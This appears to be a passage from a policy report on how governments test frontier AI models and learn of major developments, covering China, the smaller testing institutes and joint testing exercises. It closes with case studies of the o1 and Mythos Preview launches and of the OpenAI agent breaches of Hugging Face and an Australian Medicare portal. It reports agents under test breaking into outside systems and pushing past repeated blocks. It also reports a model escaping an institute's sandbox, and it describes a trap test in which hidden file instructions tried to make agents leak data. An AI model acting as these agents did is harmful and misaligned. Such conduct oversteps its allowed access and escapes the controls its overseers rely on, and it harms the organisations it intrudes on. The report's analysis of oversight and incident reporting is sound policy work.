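| Trend analysis | More than 40 evaluations to draw on by May 2026 | No current public series of results |
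| Staff and money | Security agencies can add people and facilities | Small testing centre without a permanent director |
| Independence | GAO can investigate for Congress | White House control over publication and, reportedly, staff |
| Route to decisions | Security officials can reach the president and restrict a model quickly | Test results may have little influence |

Classified work could be better than this table suggests. The NSA may have excellent tests and a detailed record of how models are improving. But Congress and the public can't assume that it does while the government withholds even the framework's basic rules.

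Congress could fix some of these weaknesses. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's role into law, raise its budget to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license the private organisations that audit AI companies. A legal mandate would make it harder for an administration to sideline the centre, but neither proposal, as Transformer describes them, would require developers to give the centre their models.

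Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO test and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks.

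## What do other governments do, and what do governments do together?

Chinese companies build some of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese government can demand information from them that most other governments have to ask for. It publishes little of what it learns. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia have built smaller testing institutes, whose best-documented work is a series of joint exercises. These exercises have improved testing methods, but they were not designed to give early warning of a new model.

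### China has many rules and few published results

No single Chinese body is responsible for evaluating frontier models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight state bodies with a stake in this work, from the internet regulator to the army, and concludes that China still lacks one with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has the most direct legal power. Under China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can inspect the service and ask about its training data. But the measures do not cover systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China,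 including those it deploys only internally.

A national standard for the assessment requires companies to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Most of the listed risks concern what a model says, such as political or discriminatory content, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking. The CAC publishes lists of registered services but not their scores, so outsiders cannot tell from the lists how capable the services are.

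Chinese officials have since paid more attention to loss of control. NDTV's *Explained* traces this to a safety framework of September 2024, which said future AI might obtain resources and replicate itself. The CAC expanded the framework a year later. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports a third version that covers agents and open-source models, but the article is from a little-known news site.

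In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials rely on developers' duties, security assessments and outside testing, and have not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that a state-led project to build a safety benchmark for large models had begun by July and addresses problems such as data leaks and false answers.

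The most useful published tests come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested Chinese and foreign models for several severe risks, including hacking, self-replication and help with biological weapons. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", but the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed a lower warning line for biological and chemical risks.

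China also has a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which dates from February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* notes that CnAISDA says its role is to represent China in dialogue with those institutes. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion of frontier AI evaluation and standards in Shanghai (Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026).

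China's government gained another source of information in October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its export control list. While the ministry considers the final rules, companies must already register when they sell or license these technologies abroad, or when a foreign entity takes control of them. ChinaTalk thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license. The register could help officials track where Chinese AI is exported, but it wouldn't measure how capable that AI is.

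Foreign governments can partly make up for China's secrecy by testing its open-weight models. UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around the institute's sandbox in August. If the new export rules discouraged companies from publishing weights, other governments would lose much of their ability to assess Chinese AI. Chinese testers already have this problem with American models. The state security minister has warned that Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure, but nobody in China can download and examine either model.

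### What the smaller institutes have built

Ten governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published reports on three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used those reports to work out what each institute did.

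| Government | Documented work in the joint exercises |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Helped lead all three; ran most of the multilingual tests on its own platform, Moonshot |
| South Korea | Ran its own tests of how model size and randomness settings affect agents' safety |
| Australia | Ran models in two exercises, drawing on researchers at its national science agency |
| Japan | Analysed results in Japanese; checked Singapore's scoring of the English tests |
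| Canada | Analysed results in Cantonese and Farsi; no record of running models |
| India | Not a member, although the exercises tested Hindi and Telugu |

Singapore has the strongest record of the six. Canada's limited role is more surprising, because Canada is a rich country with a respected AI research community. Adan and colleagues couldn't tell whether Canada chose that role. Limited funding may be part of the reason. The Canadian government launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of UK AISI's estimated annual budget.

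Britain and the United States initially went further than the network's exercises. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to the AI Security Institute.

### Three institutes, one model and different scores

In the network's first exercise, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They deliberately used easy public benchmarks, because they wanted to compare their methods. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores:

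| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed mainly because of technical mistakes. The institutes shared their code and transcripts, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's score rose by more than six points after they fixed these problems.

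The reading scores differed because the testers prompted the model differently. The American team let it reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions and didn't ask for reasoning. Both approaches are valid, since the first measures what the model can do with help and the second is closer to casual use. But an official comparing one model tested in London with another tested in Washington could mistake a nine-point gap caused by prompting for a difference in ability.

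### Testing agents in nine languages

The second exercise included a test of models' safeguards in ten languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested agents. Every member except the United States took part.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. In the first, led by Singapore, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send someone's data to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so nothing the agents did could affect real people.

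The larger model behaved acceptably in 46 per cent of tasks on average, and the smaller one in 23 per cent. Refusing or failing to complete an innocent task also counted as a failure, so the agents did not necessarily do harm in the remaining tasks. With 156 tasks and a single run, the margin of error for the larger model is about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

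AI models also marked the results, and even the better AI judge disagreed with the human scorers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language. The AI judges were usually too lenient, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on them in those languages could easily overestimate how safe an agent was.

For the second set of tests, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open-source models on 119 hacking tasks, ten times each. They varied the settings to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, while removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Faults in the test environment turned up in 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

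Some of the lessons are out of date. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped these models, but the following spring Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise. The network has since concentrated on guidance. It completed its first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and find errors in logs. Guidance on agents is due to follow. Common methods should prevent some of the discrepancies seen in the first exercise, but they don't give any member access to an unreleased model.

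### What a country without frontier developers can do

A government can start by testing public models, and this may take very little equipment. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of a small open-weight Llama model that took about two hours on a single consumer computer. Given the same 75 harmful requests in six languages, the model produced no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

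This is reasonable evidence that the model's safeguards were weaker outside English, but not that they differed among the five languages. A small AI model also scored the answers, which is risky because larger models were unreliable judges in some of the same languages. A government repeating the test on a stronger model should have native speakers check the answers.

A small institute can add most through its local knowledge. Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, for the agent exercise. Canadian analysts found that agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi. They concluded that the agents were less competent in Farsi rather than more careful, which they could not have learned from the pass rate alone. They expected the agents to become more dangerous as they improved. A country could also specialise in a sector,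 for example by testing agents on its own tax or banking procedures.

For most other risks, a small country will have to rely on findings from elsewhere. It still needs a few people who can tell whether a foreign test applies to its own hospitals or power stations. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start by identifying the decision their work will inform and what result would change it, according to a summary by UK AISI. They can then run a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something.

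A country can take part in joint tests and still depend on others to run them. Kenya designed tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that all of them relied on temporary resources, such as grants or free credits from technology companies. They found no documented case of a project getting access to a model before its release. They recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

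A small state could also bargain for access by making it a condition of government contracts, or by negotiating alongside other customers. This would probably work better for getting enough access to test a released model thoroughly than for getting access before release. Even UK AISI, with its money and reputation, could not get access to Mythos 5.1 when the US government objected.

### Evidence that arrives once a year

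Governments that can't run many tests can turn to two international summaries. The first is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries took part in its interim edition of May 2024, according to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report*. The report reviews published research instead of testing models, and advisers nominated by governments comment on the drafts. It gives officials a shared account of where the evidence is strong and where experts disagree.

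Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in the autumn between them. The 2026 edition came out two months before UK AISI reported on Mythos Preview. By December 2026 its evidence was at least ten months old. If the frontier time horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown almost sixfold in those ten months.

The second summary comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its AI Capability Indicators compare AI with human abilities in nine areas, including language, problem solving and handling objects. Experts in AI and psychology review the evidence and rate current systems on a five-level scale in each area. In the first version, published as a trial in June 2025, they rated the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area.

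These ratings were about half a year old when they were published, and the levels are so broad that a model could improve a lot without reaching the next one. These limits matter more to a security agency than to an education ministry planning a curriculum. Neither summary can replace regular testing for a government that may have to respond within weeks.

### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also set up a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Greek news site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

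In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said either country would be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the alert channel was still under development on 12 November. There is no public sign that either side has used it.

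Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into systems in either country was one likely trigger for its use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

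Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. The American system is still only planned.

Some Chinese experts want to go much further. A report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, proposes shared testing platforms, cross-border early warnings and emergency procedures for halting the release of a dangerous model, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

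## Have governments learned of major developments in time?

Governments have sometimes learned of major developments in time. The British government had access to OpenAI's first reasoning model and to Anthropic's Mythos Preview before their public release. But when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI itself took days or weeks to notice, and the Australian government did not hear for 12 weeks that one of its websites was affected.

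A government can miss a development because nobody has detected it or understood how large it is, because a company knows something that officials don't, or because officials have the information but do nothing useful with it in time. A law that makes companies report what they know doesn't help with developments they haven't noticed.

The four cases below can't show how often each failure happens. All four are well known. A development that nobody noticed leaves no record, and a private warning that worked may not leave one either. Two of the cases involve the same company in the same summer, and many of the dates come from the companies themselves.

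| Case | When the developer knew | When a government body knew | When the public knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models: o1 | Before launch | Before launch, through early access | 12 September 2024 | Published test results 97 days after launch |
| Reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 | By 20 November 2024, when it showed a preview | No known early access outside China | Full model on 20 January 2025 | Italy restricted the service after 10 days; Australia banned it from official devices after 15 |
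| Claude Mythos Preview | Before the announcement | Before release | Early April 2026 | UK warned businesses after about a week; US order followed after about eight |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 20 July 2026, 9 days after the attack began | Unclear | Breach on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | EU questioned developers about five weeks after OpenAI's admission |
| Medicare portal | By 12 August 2026, 54 days after the breach | 10 September, after 83 days | 24 September, after 97 days | Australia accepted 18 recommendations on 10 November |

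### Reasoning models, September 2024 to January 2025

When OpenAI launched a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, it said it had given the British and American institutes early access to a research version. Officials in both countries therefore knew about the model before the public did, though it is unclear how much earlier OpenAI had recognised its importance.

Official assessments had allowed for a sudden advance but had not predicted this one. The interim *International AI Safety Report* of May 2024 recorded that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The first full edition discussed o1, but writing finished on 5 December 2024, and the chair had to add a note about o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, before publication. The report came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after the release of DeepSeek-R1.

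The two institutes published their joint tests of o1 on 18 December. On most tasks, o1 performed about as well as the best earlier models, although it solved some cryptography problems that they had not. A minister reading those results would have had little reason to expect progress to speed up soon.

That took much longer to establish. In 2025, METR raised the possibility of a faster trend, but UK AISI did not cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking from eight months to 4.7 until February 2026, about 17 months after o1's launch. Over 17 months, a time horizon would grow about 4.4-fold at the older rate and about 12-fold at the newer one, so a government relying on the older figure would have underestimated the growth by a factor of nearly three.

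This was a failure to measure, but part of the delay was unavoidable because the institute needed results from several reasoning models before it could revise its estimate of the trend.

Governments outside China had no known early access to DeepSeek-R1, but they had some warning because DeepSeek had shown a preview two months before the release. A compute threshold like the EU's would not have given them any more warning. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training that model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

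Some governments reacted within days, mainly to the risk that a Chinese company would hold their citizens' or officials' data. Italy's data protection authority restricted the service on 30 January, and Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February. These precautions may have been sensible, but they did not limit the spread of reasoning ability through a model that anyone could download.

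The American testing centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1's release. R1 was open-weight, so lack of access doesn't explain the delay. The centre may have briefed officials privately much earlier, in which case the delay affected only the public.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Mythos Preview is the clearest success of the four. UK AISI had access before release, and ministers passed its findings to businesses about a week after Anthropic's announcement. If the frontier horizon doubles every four months, it grows by only about 4 per cent in a week. Anthropic had known about the model for longer, because it used it internally before the announcement.

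The American response was slower. On 2 June, about eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. Officials finished the framework for those reviews at the end of July, almost 16 weeks after the announcement. The order's focus on hacking suggests that it was a response to Mythos. If so, the frontier horizon could nearly have doubled before the framework was ready.

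Other countries' agencies also took time to issue a joint warning. On 22 June, about 11 weeks after the announcement, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) also urged leaders to strengthen basic security practices and reduce their exposure. The statement doesn't tie the warning to Mythos, and individual agencies may have acted earlier in private.

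Like the British letter, the statement mostly repeated standard advice. A company that has ignored such advice for years won't necessarily follow it just because the warning came quickly. The time organisations take to fix their systems is therefore a better measure of whether governments acted in time than the date of a letter.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face warned the public of a breach on 16 July, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that they were probably its own, and said so the next day. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, both with safeguards reduced for the test.

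The victim therefore raised the alarm four days before the developer identified its own agents as the attackers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site on 13 May, 59 days before the main attack and 69 days before OpenAI's public admission.

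Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this behaviour in May. Outside experts agreed that the activity matched that of OpenAI's agents, though the researchers who reviewed it found no evidence that the May probing led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. It has also accepted that some early signals should have led to a faster response. In its August report, OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security, according to Otto (2026) in *OpenAI*, an article for the news site CyberScoop.

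It is unclear whether any state body learned of the attack before the public. Hugging Face or OpenAI could have told the police or a security agency in confidence, so the lack of a public record doesn't prove that governments didn't know. But a government would have struggled to find the problem through its own tests. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports OpenAI's statement that the main driver was a research model it used only internally. For most of the period, the failure was one of measurement inside the company.

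After OpenAI admitted its role, officials knew that agents under test could attack real systems. Four days later, agents in UK AISI's own test runs began doing so. The institute, which exists to warn others, may have planned these runs well before OpenAI's announcement, but it didn't act on the warning in time.

The EU sent its first formal questions to developers 34 or 39 days after OpenAI's admission, as accounts of the date differ. The White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors came 70 days after the admission.

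### The Australian Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent was repeatedly blocked and "didn't accept no for an answer". The portal held totals on healthcare use and no patient records.

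The fullest account of the delays comes from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) used them to reconstruct the timeline. All dates are in Australian time.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
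| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | About 19 September | 92 |
| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the more familiar count of 84 days. It starts from 18 June, the date in the United States when the agent entered the portal, but uses the Australian date for the email. In either country's time the gap was 83 days. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which conflicts with the released documents and is probably a mistake.)

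For up to 54 of those days, nobody seems to have known about the incident. OpenAI found it only when it searched billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia didn't detect it, and Albanese asked investigators to find out why. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

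The next 29 days of delay arose because OpenAI did not pass on what it knew. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". A false alarm wastes the victim's time, and a premature public statement could reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it, but neither reason prevents a company from sending a short private warning. Kwon accepted this at the hearing, saying OpenAI had learned that it was better to share partial information.

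OpenAI had other opportunities to disclose the breach. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (unintended actions by its models), with six example incidents. Tom's Hardware points out that the Medicare breach was not among them, possibly because the framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a slower track.

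The government then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for cyber security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read the email about 36 hours after it arrived, spent the next working days confirming the weakness, and told the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The AI Safety Institute, the body most likely to understand a misbehaving agent, heard about it nine days after the email. Ministers weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

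Some of this was reasonable, because the mailbox also received hoaxes and an agency should check a claim before alerting the prime minister. But this message came from a leading AI company and described an intrusion by its own model. A rule sending any such message straight to the cyber security centre and the AI Safety Institute would probably have saved most of the nine days.

Three days after the breach, the Five Eyes agencies, including Australia's, published their warning about AI and cyber threats. Australia has also advised government bodies to replace or isolate old computer systems because of frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. The Medicare portal was one of these old systems, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Services Australia has since closed it, and its data has moved to more secure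 systems.

The direct harm was small. Marles said the agent had reached information that was "not particularly sensitive" and is now public. He also described the agents' contact with three other Australian bodies as entirely normal. However, the released documents show that the same agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI apologised on 29 September for its handling of the incident, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

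On 10 November, two months after the email, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends officials consider time limits for reporting but creates no duty to report.

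Marles said the review showed that Australia already had very good cyber security protections. Outsiders can't easily reconcile this with the undetected breach, because the government published only the review's recommendations, apparently for security reasons. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents.

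Australia's experience may not be unusual. OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of similar activity by 25 September, and more than 100 by early October. MeriTalk cites newspaper reports that the organisations included the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the departments of Education and Commerce.

### Where early warning has worked

The institutes learned early about o1 and Mythos Preview because both models were due for release and the developers had agreed to let governments test them first. UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The agents behind the two breaches were running inside OpenAI, in training or evaluation, and early access to finished models did not let officials see this activity.

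Governments can also get useful warnings without early access. In October, security researchers used AI to find serious weaknesses in a widely used programming language. Several Australian government websites went offline while staff urgently patched them. The government had learned of the weaknesses from the researchers' public report rather than from an intruder.

OpenAI also deserves some credit for finding the Medicare breach and reporting it, however late. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Its search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few governments could afford to repeat the search, even with OpenAI's records, so they depend on the company to search thoroughly and report what it finds.

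Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for similar incidents on Australian government systems and found none. It said it would notify the authorities within days if it detected one, and both companies said they would welcome compulsory reporting. But such a promise applies only once a company detects an incident. At the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April.
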